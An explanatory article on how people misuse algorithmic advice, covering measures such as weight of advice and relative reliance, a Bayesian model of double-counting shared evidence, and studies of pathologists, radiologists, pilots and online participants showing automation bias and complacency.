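# Cognitive biases in using algorithmic advice, and machines that prompt people to correct them

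## A person who decides and a machine that advises

Algorithmic advice is an estimate, score, label or recommendation that a computer program produces for a person making a decision. Doctors receive it with medical images, judges in defendants' files, and control-room staff as alarms. The person makes the final decision because the programs make mistakes and, in medicine, also because the law on liability for a machine's errors is unsettled. Psychologists and computer scientists have described several systematic ways in which people misuse this advice, and some researchers now propose machines that detect a badly made decision and prompt the person to revise it.

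The operator is the person who receives a machine's advice and makes the final decision.

### One decision, step by step

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a stained slice of tissue are tumour cells. Genetic testing by direct DNA sequencing needs a share of about 25 per cent, because with too little tumour DNA in the sample the test can miss a mutation. Counting by hand would be more accurate but takes too long for daily work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates of the same slide differ widely. Programs that find and classify each cell can also produce an estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate.

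The decision has five steps. The pathologist examines the slide (own evidence) and arrives at, say, 40 per cent (first judgement). The program gives 60 per cent (advice). The pathologist enters 45 per cent (final decision). Later the pathologist may find out how close this estimate was (feedback).

Feedback is often the weakest step, as it is here. If the pathologist overestimates a sample that is really below the threshold, the laboratory runs the genetic test, which misses the mutation and comes back negative. The pathologist can't distinguish this false negative from a true one, and so doesn't learn that the estimate was wrong. The program's accuracy is no easier to learn from experience. The program that Rosbach and colleagues used was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so neither accepting all of its advice nor ignoring all of it would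 have been sensible.

The steps need not come in this order. If the software shows its figure together with the slide, the pathologist cannot form an independent first judgement. Design choices like this steer people, and a designer can make them deliberately. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or materially changing incentives. For example, a screen could highlight every estimate within five percentage points of the 25 per cent threshold. The pathologist could still enter any number and would face no penalty for ignoring the highlight.

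### Cognitive bias and the two kinds of thinking

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning. A pathologist whose estimates of tumour cells miss by ten points, too high as often as too low, is imprecise but not biased. The pathologist is biased if the errors consistently lean towards whatever number came up first. A careful count provides the standard for these estimates, but the standard for using advice is harder to set, as the measures below will show.

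The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that such errors come from mental shortcuts that usually serve people well. Psychologists often link these shortcuts to fast thinking, which takes little effort and is hard to explain afterwards. A doctor who recognises a disease at a glance is thinking fast. Deliberate thinking is slower and more tiring, and it follows steps that a person can report. Psychologists dispute the details of this rough description. They disagree about whether fast and deliberate thinking are two separate systems or two ends of one scale, and about how often deliberation corrects a fast answer rather than finding reasons for it.

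Fast thinking can also be right. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Kahneman and Gary Klein on the intuition that experts build up over years, which helps them recognise patterns but is still open to bias. Pathologists routinely rely on this intuition when they judge slides by eye.

### How far the operator moves

Experimenters study the use of advice with a design called the judge–advisor system. The judge, who need have nothing to do with a court, gives an answer, receives an advisor's answer, and may then revise. The judge is the operator, and the advisor can be a person or a program. Because the design records a first judgement, it allows a simple measure of the advice's influence on a numerical estimate. The weight of advice is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

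weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the pathologist who started at 40, saw advice of 60 and entered 45, the weight is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 5 / 20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the operator ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the operator adopted it. The final answer is a weighted average of the initial estimate and the advice, in this case: 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45.

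*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models people as weighting each source by how precise they believe it to be. Under that assumption, a weight of w on the advice implies that the operator believes it is w / (1 − w) times as precise as the first estimate. A weight of 0.25 gives a ratio of one third, so the pathologist acts as if the program's figure were one third as precise as an unaided look at the slide. Whether that is too little depends on how good the program and the pathologist really are, which the ratio does not measure.

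The formula also has practical defects. It divides by zero if the advice equals the first estimate. If the two are close, small movements can give extreme weights. For example, a pathologist who starts at 40, sees 41 and settles on 43 gets a weight of 3. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice. Many researchers clip all weights to the range from 0 to 1, which hides such reactions. Rosbach and colleagues use a variant that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. It stays between 0 and 1, and it also gives 0.25 for a first estimate of 40, advice of 60 and a final estimate of 45. But it ignores the direction of the movement. If the pathologist moves away from the advice, from 40 down to 35, the score is 5 / (5 + 25), or about 0.17, which looks like mild acceptance.

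Some of the change measured across the two-week gap in the pathology experiment may have nothing to do with the advice. Even without the program, a pathologist who saw the same slide again after two weeks would probably not give exactly the same number.

### Right and wrong answers

Many decisions have only two answers. The 25 per cent threshold turns the pathologist's estimate into a decision about whether the sample has enough tumour cells. In such decisions, what matters is whether the first judgement and the advice were right, not distance. Each can be right or wrong, so there are four combinations.

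Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, or giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, or giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants. Reliance can be measured by counting how often operators accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this count includes cases where the operator already had the right answer and the program merely confirmed it. In those cases, the final decision doesn't show how the operator treats advice.

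They therefore set aside the cases in which program and operator agreed from the start, and compute two rates from the others:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the operator switched to the advice, out of all cases in which only the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the operator held firm, out of all cases in which only the operator was right.

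To see what the rates add, suppose two pathologists each judge 100 samples against the threshold. Both are right on 70 before seeing any advice, and the program is right on 80.

| First judgement | Advice | Samples | Final answers of pathologist A that match the advice | Final answers of pathologist B that match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| right | wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
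| wrong | right | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both pathologists agree with the program in 90 per cent of cases, so a hospital that recorded only agreement could not distinguish them. Pathologist A switches in all 20 cases where only the program is right and holds firm in all 10 where only A is right, so both rates are 100 per cent. A finishes with 90 right answers, more than the program. Pathologist B switches in 10 of the 20 cases where only the program is right and in all 10 where only B is right, so B's rates are 50 per cent and zero. B finishes with 70 right answers, the same as without the program.

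Real operators look more like B than like A, at least in the experiment that Schemmer and colleagues ran to try out their measure. Participants recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a program's verdict, on a set of reviews where the program was right exactly half the time. Those who saw only the verdict switched in 29.6 per cent of the cases where only the program was right, and held firm in 71.9 per cent of the cases where only they were. The paper takes the 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems generous. These participants switched to the wrong answer in the other 28.1 per cent, almost as often as they switched to the right one, so the 71.9 per cent reflects a general reluctance to switch more than an ability to recognise wrong advice. Their accuracy fell from 55.5 to 53.9 per cent once they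 had the advice.

That experiment, from 2023, used a fairly simple text classifier and participants with no special training. A more recent one, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also reports results separately for right and wrong advice. Adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that people became better at spotting errors. They correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

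Researchers have not settled on one way of counting. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the plain count and ten that used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The choice matters most for the bottom row of the table, where operator and program make the same mistake. The plain count includes that row as over-reliance, so pathologist A, who never gave up a right answer, is counted as accepting half of all wrong advice (10 cases of 20). Schemmer and colleagues leave the row out. Denominators vary as well. Rosbach and colleagues count the cases in which a person abandoned a right first judgement for wrong advice, and divide by all assisted decisions. That gives 10 per cent for pathologist B, compared with 100 per cent on the relative measure. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing published rates has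 to check which measure each paper uses.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection to counting over-reliance in hindsight. Operators cannot see whether advice is right and can at best judge how probable it is. If everything on the slide and the screen makes the program's answer 70 per cent likely, accepting it is reasonable even when it turns out wrong, yet a hindsight count would still treat that case as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the program when the two disagree, and compare it with the level that an ideally rational person would choose on the same information. They then split the shortfall in results into the part due to following the program too often or too seldom and the part due to following it in the wrong cases.

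Pathologists A and B both followed the program in 20 of 30 disagreements, so they relied on it equally. If the slides hold enough information to tell good advice from bad, A's 90 right answers are the best attainable, and B got 20 fewer entirely because B followed the program in the wrong cases. A third pathologist who accepted all the program's advice would get 80 right, falling 10 short by relying on it too much. That pathologist needs to follow the program less often, whereas B follows it often enough but needs help telling when to do so.

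### Trust is a different thing

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on explainable AI (XAI) should distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, which often ask operators whether they trust a system. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record, for instance as the weight of advice. The paper describes two earlier experiments that both claimed to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the program and found that explanations raised trust. The other used a questionnaire and found that they did not. These results need not conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

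People can rely on advice without trusting the adviser. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Conversely, a customer who generally trusts the adviser may reject a particular recommendation. In a 2003 experiment cited by Scharowski and colleagues, participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

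People's own reports of how far they rely on an AI system are only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two among its participants, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would only predict how often people accept advice, not whether they accept it in the right cases, as pathologists A and B show.

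### Where the biases enter

The main biases in using advice act at different steps of the decision. None of the five in the table starts at the feedback step, though poor feedback helps all of them persist. The table matches biases to steps only approximately, because a bias can act at more than one step. For example, anchoring can start from the program's figure if that is the first number the operator sees.

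| Step | Bias | In the pathologist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Own evidence | Automation bias: letting a machine's output replace one's own search for and checking of evidence | The pathologist sees the program's figure and hardly examines the slide |
| First judgement | Anchoring: adjusting too little from the first value or impression | A first glance suggests 40 per cent, and later estimates stay close to it |
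| Advice | Algorithm aversion: rejecting an algorithm's advice where the same advice from a person would be accepted, or although the algorithm is more accurate | The pathologist dismisses a figure that would have been persuasive from a colleague |
| Advice | Selective adherence: following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignoring it otherwise | The pathologist takes up the figure only when it matches expectations about this kind of patient |
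| Final decision | Correlation neglect: treating two sources as independent although they share evidence | The pathologist counts the program's figure as a fresh second opinion, though both rest on the same slide |

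## How much weight advice deserves, and counting shared evidence twice

How much weight a program's figure deserves depends on how accurate the program and the pathologist each are, and on how much of the program's evidence the pathologist already has. A program that detects cells the pathologist missed supplies new evidence, but one that responds to the same dark, crowded nuclei the pathologist noticed mostly duplicates evidence the pathologist already has.

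Bayes' rule, the probability rule for updating a belief on new evidence, is a standard for judging what such advice is worth. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use it in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* to work out what an ideal operator would do with partly redundant advice, and what happens to operators who fall short of that ideal.

### Putting evidence on one scale

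The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if a sample is above the 25 per cent threshold than if the sample is below. If the two are equally likely before anyone looks, and the slide gives a ratio of 4, the odds that the sample is above the threshold are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Independent evidence multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so a program whose evidence has a ratio of 3 would raise them to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent.

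Now suppose the program relies only on features the pathologist has already taken into account. The odds should stay at 4 to 1. A pathologist who multiplies the odds anyway and arrives at 92 per cent has counted those features twice, an error called correlation neglect.

Kong and colleagues work with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because it turns multiplication into addition. Its sign shows which of the two answers the evidence favours. They write ℓH for the human's log-likelihood ratio and ℓA for the AI's. Each is a sum over cues, the separate pieces of evidence a person or program might pick up.

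- The capabilities τH and τA measure how informative each side's evidence is. With capability τ, the log-likelihood ratio favours the right answer by τ on average, with a standard deviation of √(2τ).
- The overlap λ is the share of the program's cues that the operator also has. At λ = 0.5, half of the program's evidence is new to the operator.

Someone who relies on one source alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve to the left of a point x standard deviations above its centre. If the capability τ is 2, this probability is Φ(1), or 84.1 per cent.

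Improving a program doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, which is the share of the program's cues that the operator also knows. Suppose a field has 100 cues and the operator knows 40 of them. A program that picks up 20 cues at random will share about 8 with the operator, and one that picks up 60 will share about 24, so the overlap is about 0.4 in both cases. Real programs don't pick up cues at random, so the overlap can still differ between two programs in the same field.

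### What an ideal operator does

The operator in the model chooses an answer by the sign of a weighted sum, wH ℓH + wA ℓA. Awareness, α, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well the operator allows for the overlap: the operator acts as if it were α times its true size. Trust, β, multiplies the weight on the program's evidence, and full trust is 1. The weights are:

wH = (τH − α λ τA) / (τH − α² λ² τA)

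wA = β × τH (1 − α λ) / (τH − α² λ² τA)

An ideal operator has α = 1 and β = 1. If there is no overlap, this operator gives both sources a weight of 1, even when the program is weak, because a weak program produces log-likelihood ratios close to zero and its advice already counts for little. If the overlap is complete, the ideal weight on the program is zero. With partial overlap (τH = 2, τA = 1 and λ = 0.5), the ideal weights are 0.86 on the operator's evidence and 0.57 on the program's. An operator with full trust and no awareness gives both a weight of 1 whatever the overlap.

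In this model, "trust" describes behaviour, so it is closer to reliance than to the attitude that questionnaires measure. It also differs from a belief about the program's accuracy, because even an operator who thinks a program is not very accurate should take its report of 90 per cent at face value if its probabilities are well calibrated. An operator with β below 1 acts as though the program's probabilities were too extreme.

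The assisted operator is right with probability Φ(r), where

r = (wH τH + wA τA) / √(2 (wH² τH + wA² τA + 2 wH wA τA λ))

The top of the fraction is the average pull towards the right answer, and the bottom is how much that pull varies from case to case. The last term under the root grows with the overlap. When both sides share misleading cues, the cues push both towards the wrong answer, so their errors don't cancel.

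### How a better program can do more harm

Suppose that the operator has τH = 2, trusts the program fully and neglects the overlap, which is complete (λ = 1). Both weights are then 1, and the formula reduces to

r = (2 + τA) / √(2 (2 + 3τA))

For a program with τA = 0.2, this gives 2.2 / √5.2 = 0.965, and Φ(0.965) is 83.3 per cent. For τA = 0.67, it gives 2.67 / √8.02 = 0.943, or 82.7 per cent. Both figures are below the 84.1 per cent the operator would have achieved alone, and the more capable program lowers accuracy more.

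| Program's capability τA | Program alone | Operator alone | Operator with advice, neglecting the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.4% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| 0.67 | 71.9% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| 1.5 | 80.7% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

An ideal operator would ignore the program and stay at 84.1 per cent in every row. If the operator's evidence consists of ten equally informative cues, a program with τA = 0.2 has one of them, so the neglectful operator counts that cue twice and the other nine once. A program with three of the cues distorts their relative weights more, so the harm rises. Once the program has nearly all ten, almost every cue counts twice, so their weights are nearly equal again and the harm falls. With complete overlap and full trust, the harm peaks when the program is a third as capable as the operator.

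When the two are equally capable, neglect makes the operator too confident but doesn't change the choice. The ideal weights are then both 1/(1 + λ), while a neglectful operator with full trust uses 1 and 1, so the neglectful sum is the ideal sum multiplied by 1 + λ. Because 1 + λ is positive, the two sums have the same sign and both operators choose the same answer. If pathologist and program each see odds of 4 to 1 and the overlap is one half, the ideal operator ends up 86 per cent sure, while the neglectful one ends up 94 per cent sure and so may not bother to ask a colleague.

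The loss of accuracy in the table is small. For an operator with full trust, when both answers are equally likely beforehand, the formula limits the loss from neglect to about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. Too much trust increases the loss, and with β = 2 the accuracy of the operator in the second row falls to 80.8 per cent.

### When assistance helps, and when distrust protects

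Kong and colleagues divide the possible situations into regions according to who would be most accurate. In the region of complementarity, the assisted operator beats both the unaided operator and the program. In the region of impairment, the operator would do best without the program, and in the region of automation, the program would do best without the operator. For an operator who neglects the overlap completely, assistance beats working alone when

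τA > τH (β + 2λ − 2) / β

and the program alone beats the assisted operator when

τA > τH (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

If the overlap is at most 1 − β/2, the first threshold is zero or negative, so any program helps. The table gives both thresholds as multiples of the operator's own capability.

| Overlap λ | Trust β | Operator does best alone if τA/τH is below | Program does best alone if τA/τH is above |
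|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (never) | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | (never) | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

More overlap narrows the range of program capability in which working together is best. At an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, the program has to be between 0.8 and 1.07 times as capable as the operator. An ideal operator would never do worse than the program, because they could always copy it. If there is any overlap and the program keeps improving, a neglectful operator always ends up doing worse than the program.

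Lower trust moves both thresholds down and therefore protects operators from weak, redundant programs. The operator who fell to 82.7 per cent with a program of τA = 0.67 would have reached 84.0 per cent with a quarter of full trust. That operator would still count cues twice, but would give the second count much less weight. Lower trust reduces accuracy when the program is strong and brings new evidence. With τH = 2, τA = 4 and no overlap, an operator is right 95.8 per cent of the time with full trust, but 92.1 per cent with a quarter of full trust, the same as the program would achieve alone. So a training course that brought everyone to full trust would help some operators and harm others, unless it also taught them to allow for the overlap.

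*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and more general paper from the same group, splits the effect of advice into a gain and a penalty. The gain is what an ideal operator would get from the program's information on top of what the operator already knows. The penalty is what the real operator loses by using that information badly, and advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the gain. In classical decision theory, extra information can't hurt because an ideal decision-maker can ignore it, but it can hurt someone who doesn't realise that it repeats what they already know.

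The two papers differ on what happens at high overlap. Amin and colleagues find that the best arrangement jumps straight from the operator alone to the program alone, without a stage where assistance is best. In the later model, this jump happens only at complete overlap if both answers are equally likely beforehand, but it can happen at lower overlap if one answer is more common, as is usually the case in medicine.

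### A test with exam questions

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset that Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman published in 2025. To create the dataset, they had 643 people recruited online answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They randomly gave each person one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Kong and colleagues used only the data in which people first recorded their own answer and confidence, then saw the language model's response and answered again. After dropping cases where the language model hadn't chosen an option, they had 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

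People's accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent with a model's help. GPT-4o was right 88.4 per cent of the time on its own, against 85.1 per cent for the people it assisted, so it falls in the region of automation. Llama-3.1-8b scored 78.7 per cent on its own and the people it assisted scored 79.5, too close to tell which was better. People behaved in much the same way with both models, so nearly all of the difference in gains came from how good the models were.

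Kong and colleagues estimated trust at 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.32), meaning that people gave the models' evidence a little over a quarter of the rational weight. A second method gave an estimate of 0.254.

It is less clear that the number measures distrust. Kong and colleagues calculated the strength of a model's evidence on each question from how often the model got that question right in up to 50 attempts, but participants saw only one response. Nobody can tell from a single response that the model would be right 50 times out of 50, so even an ideal reader might have given it less weight than the formula assigns.

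Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between a person's answer and a model's, using the person's stated confidence and the model's success rate on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to 87.7 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8b, however, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants. Kong and colleagues think people did better in that case because they could read the model's response and judge its reasoning.

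The test also could not determine how aware people were of the overlap. One method of estimation put awareness at 0.315 and the other at 1, the maximum. The two methods disagreed about the overlap itself as well:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap inferred from how people weighted the advice | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Overlap measured from which questions people and models found hard | 0.07 | 0.13 |

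Kong and colleagues prefer the direct measurement in the lower row. They rule out complete neglect, mainly because setting awareness to zero made the squared error of their fit 141 times as large. They also note that the measured overlap was positive in every resample of the data, but this shows only that there was an overlap to notice.

ChatBench is poorly suited to detecting harm from double counting. With trust at 0.285, the model predicts impairment only when overlap exceeds about 0.86, but the directly measured overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The experiment supports the claim that strong programs outperform the people they assist, but it does not test the claim about weak, redundant programs.

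### Radiologists and a program reading the same X-ray

Double counting should be easier to find when the operator and the program work from the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from the records of 324 patients. The results first appeared in a July 2023 working paper. The program, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and its developers trained it on 224,316 X-rays. The radiologists knew from their instructions that it used only the image.

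The experiment independently varied whether radiologists saw the program's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. Some radiologists assessed every patient under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between repeats. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average assessment of five experienced specialists.

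The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards its figures. Their accuracy improved with confident predictions and fell with uncertain ones. Showing them the clinical history, which the program lacked, did improve their accuracy.

An uncertain prediction can mislead someone who counts the same evidence twice. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain condition, and that a radiologist who has studied the X-ray puts the chance at 50 per cent. The program also reports 50 per cent. With a base rate of 10 per cent, that report is strong evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 9, even though 50 per cent sounds neutral. If the program used only the evidence the radiologist had already considered, the right answer is still 50 per cent. A radiologist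 who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 9 and gets 90 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In the best one, radiologists give the program's evidence too little weight relative to their own and mistakenly treat the two as independent. Agarwal and colleagues prove that too little weight, by itself, only reduces the benefit of advice and can't make anyone worse off than having none. Treating shared evidence as independent can make people worse off. Some predictions did make radiologists less accurate, so underweighting can't be the whole explanation.

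People underweight algorithmic advice for more than one reason. Alex Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that radiologists gave the program too little credit, while fact-checkers in another of his experiments mainly overrated their own knowledge.

Moehring also suggested training the programs to concentrate on what people miss, so that the advice really is independent. The model of Kong and colleagues supports this suggestion. In it, reducing the overlap makes an operator who neglects that overlap more accurate, even if the program's own accuracy stays the same. The program that scores best on its own may therefore not be the best choice for a hospital.

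### The average over 106 experiments

A single experiment can fall in any of the regions, so it helps to know what usually happens. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that reported the accuracy or quality of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 effects from these experiments as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they involve older systems.

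| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI assistance usually helped people, but people and AI together typically did worse than the better of the two alone. The last row fits the theory well. When an operator underweights a strong program's advice or miscounts the evidence, the resulting decision is less accurate than the program's own.

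Sometimes adding a person's judgement could hardly improve on the AI's accuracy. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. By the formula above, an ideal operator whose evidence was independent of the AI's would have reached only about 73.4 per cent, so almost any mistake in weighing the advice would have made the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

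The third row is harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts a risk of impairment when the program is weaker than the operator. On average, those combinations did better than either people or AI alone. Either the overlap in these experiments was mostly too low to do harm, or people could tell good advice from bad in ways the model leaves out. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their example, a bird-recognition task, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though the meta-analysis did not test this.

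The meta-analysis also didn't measure overlap, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from double counting. Underweighting alone can produce the same pattern. The results behind the average varied greatly between experiments. Decision tasks showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19 that could be due to chance.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

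Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn how good the advice was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded how each of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis set up its task. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants were not told the right answer afterwards. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In 236 of the 370 conditions, participants saw the AI's output while they were still deciding, so they had no unaided judgement to compare it with.

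With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did worse (g = −0.17). Both estimates are compatible with zero, as is the difference between them, though only just. When the AI also explained its output, the difference was larger (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). By Berger and colleagues' measure, these results are 21 times as likely if feedback makes a difference to explained advice as if it doesn't. They suggest that explanations mainly help people who can check whether the advice was right.

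This is a plausible account of part of the negative average, but it rests on comparisons between different studies. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and only 24 effects come from conditions with both feedback and explanations. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each feature that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined. Berger and colleagues also looked at three datasets that recorded every case in order. Participants gradually came to side with the AI where it was the better judge, provided something in the task signalled when it was likely to be right.

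Feedback could in principle correct double counting too. If an operator is 94 per cent sure whenever the program agrees, but turns out to be right only 86 per cent of the time, they have a reason to stop treating the agreement as independent confirmation. But the operator needs prompt and accurate results to discover this, and a pathologist whose overestimate leads to a false negative never gets them.

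## Following advice that is wrong

An operator with automation bias may hardly look at the evidence, unlike one who counts it twice. For example, a pathologist might glance at the slide and enter the program's figure of 60 per cent, in which case nobody would notice if the program had mistaken inflamed tissue for tumour.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines for clinicians. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a radiologist calls a patient back over a harmless shadow that the program marked. In an omission error, the user fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the program left unmarked.

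The weight of advice cannot measure omission errors, because a program that misses a problem gives no figure for the operator to move towards. Experimenters instead have to compare how often people find the same problem with and without the program.

### Pilots and complacency

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, when computers were taking over the job of monitoring engines and other systems in airliners. In a simulator study they published with colleagues in 1998, professional pilots received a false warning of an engine fire that the other instruments did not support. The pilots shut down the engine, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

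Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick followed this in 1999 with a simpler flight task for students. Some had only gauges, and others also had a computer that monitored the gauges and was usually right. The students without the computer did better. Those who had it missed events it failed to announce and followed recommendations that contradicted gauges they knew to be reliable. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the psychologists' conclusion that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have.

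Researchers in aviation had also described complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little to notice when it fails. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They were much better at noticing failures when monitoring the system was their only task.

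Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention explains much of both. Someone with several things to do shifts attention from a machine that seems to be working to tasks that need a person. This is a sensible use of limited attention until the machine fails. An operator can also look at an instrument without taking in what it shows, so a record of where people looked doesn't prove that they checked. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners are susceptible, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably remove the problem.

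### Why people follow wrong advice

Parasuraman and Manzey listed three reasons people follow wrong advice from machines: they save effort by checking less, they believe the machine is better than they are, and they feel it shares the responsibility.

People defer to a program more when its output takes more effort to verify, according to research summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, suggests that this may explain why AI helps with some medical tasks more than others. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it again, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

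Someone who believes that a machine is superior may check its advice, find evidence against it and still assume that the machine is right. People may defer to human experts in the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming either from an AI system or from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under either label.

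The idea of shared responsibility comes from research showing that people often try less hard when others are working on the same task. Operators may treat the program as a colleague who will catch what they miss. If so, making them answer for their own accuracy should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that this reduced errors among students. But in the 1998 simulator study, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

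The causes are hard to distinguish by looking only at the decision, because the pathologist enters 60 in every case. But they call for different remedies: easier checks, better information about the program's accuracy, or clearer accountability.

### Radiologists and mammograms

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the product didn't exist and the experimenters had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

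| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference, and all three groups scored about 80 per cent. A hospital whose program is nearly always right could therefore have trouble finding out which of its radiologists would notice a mistake.

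Because the table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, the drop of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists combines the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. A wrong category is not necessarily a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps and neighbouring ones can be hard to tell apart.

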